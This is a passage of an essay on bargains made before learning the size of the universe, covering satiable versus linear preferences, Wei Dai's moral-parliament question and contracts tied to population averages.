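| Satiable, bargain | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Linear, equal split | 0.5 | 50 | 25.25 |
| Linear, bargain | 0 | 91 | 45.5 |

The bargain leaves both groups better off on average, but it helps the satiable group only because a small universe would not satisfy that group's desires. If each member were content with one star, even a universe of the smallest estimated size would have plenty, and the group would have no reason to want insurance. The bargain is useful if people with modest desires fear that those desires will grow, or that aliens have already taken most of the territory.

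The promise also has to come before the discovery. Once everyone knew there was only 1 unit, the linear group would gain nothing by giving it up, so somebody would have to enforce the promise.

Dai asked whether a person who never made such a deal should behave as though they had. Many people are unsure whether to care about vast numbers of future lives or mainly about themselves and those close to them. Bostrom and Ord suggested picturing this uncertainty as a parliament, where each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. Before learning the size of the universe, the delegates who cared about vast numbers of lives would have traded away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Our universe now looks small in Dai's sense, so those delegates should have no votes left, but Dai still cared about the future lives.

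One commenter replied that the delegates should never transfer power unconditionally, and that any deal should say who gets what after each possible discovery. Another thought that people who learn the universe is enormous have reason to spend more on the distant future even without an imaginary deal, because their money can do more good there. The second reply seems right for individuals, but it doesn't weaken the case for real contracts between people with different desires, who can both gain if they sign before the facts are known.

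In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai accepts that a utilitarian may reject the argument from imaginary deals, and considers whether people could do good outside our universe. If a much larger universe contained a computer running ours as a simulation, our descendants might find a way to influence that larger universe. They would first have to spend part of our universe's resources on searching for such places and reasoning about them. A person who took this seriously could want any number of galaxies as computing power, for a purpose that hardly anyone dividing space today would think of. Dai thinks it would be very easy to make a mistake in this reasoning, and therefore wants people to become better at philosophy before they act on it, with help from AIs that correct their users' errors instead of merely deferring to them.

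Contracts about the size of the universe have a great advantage over contracts about desires because nobody can fake the number of galaxies. A contract could get some of the same protection by depending on averages across the population. For example, it could release part of the reserve only if the average person's use of resources had risen a thousandfold by a certain date, much as some governments tie pensions to average wages. One person among billions could hardly shift the average, so nobody would gain by exaggerating alone, provided that the rules didn't count copies. But the contract would still have to specify who should receive the extra galaxies, and people would again be tempted to exaggerate their desires.
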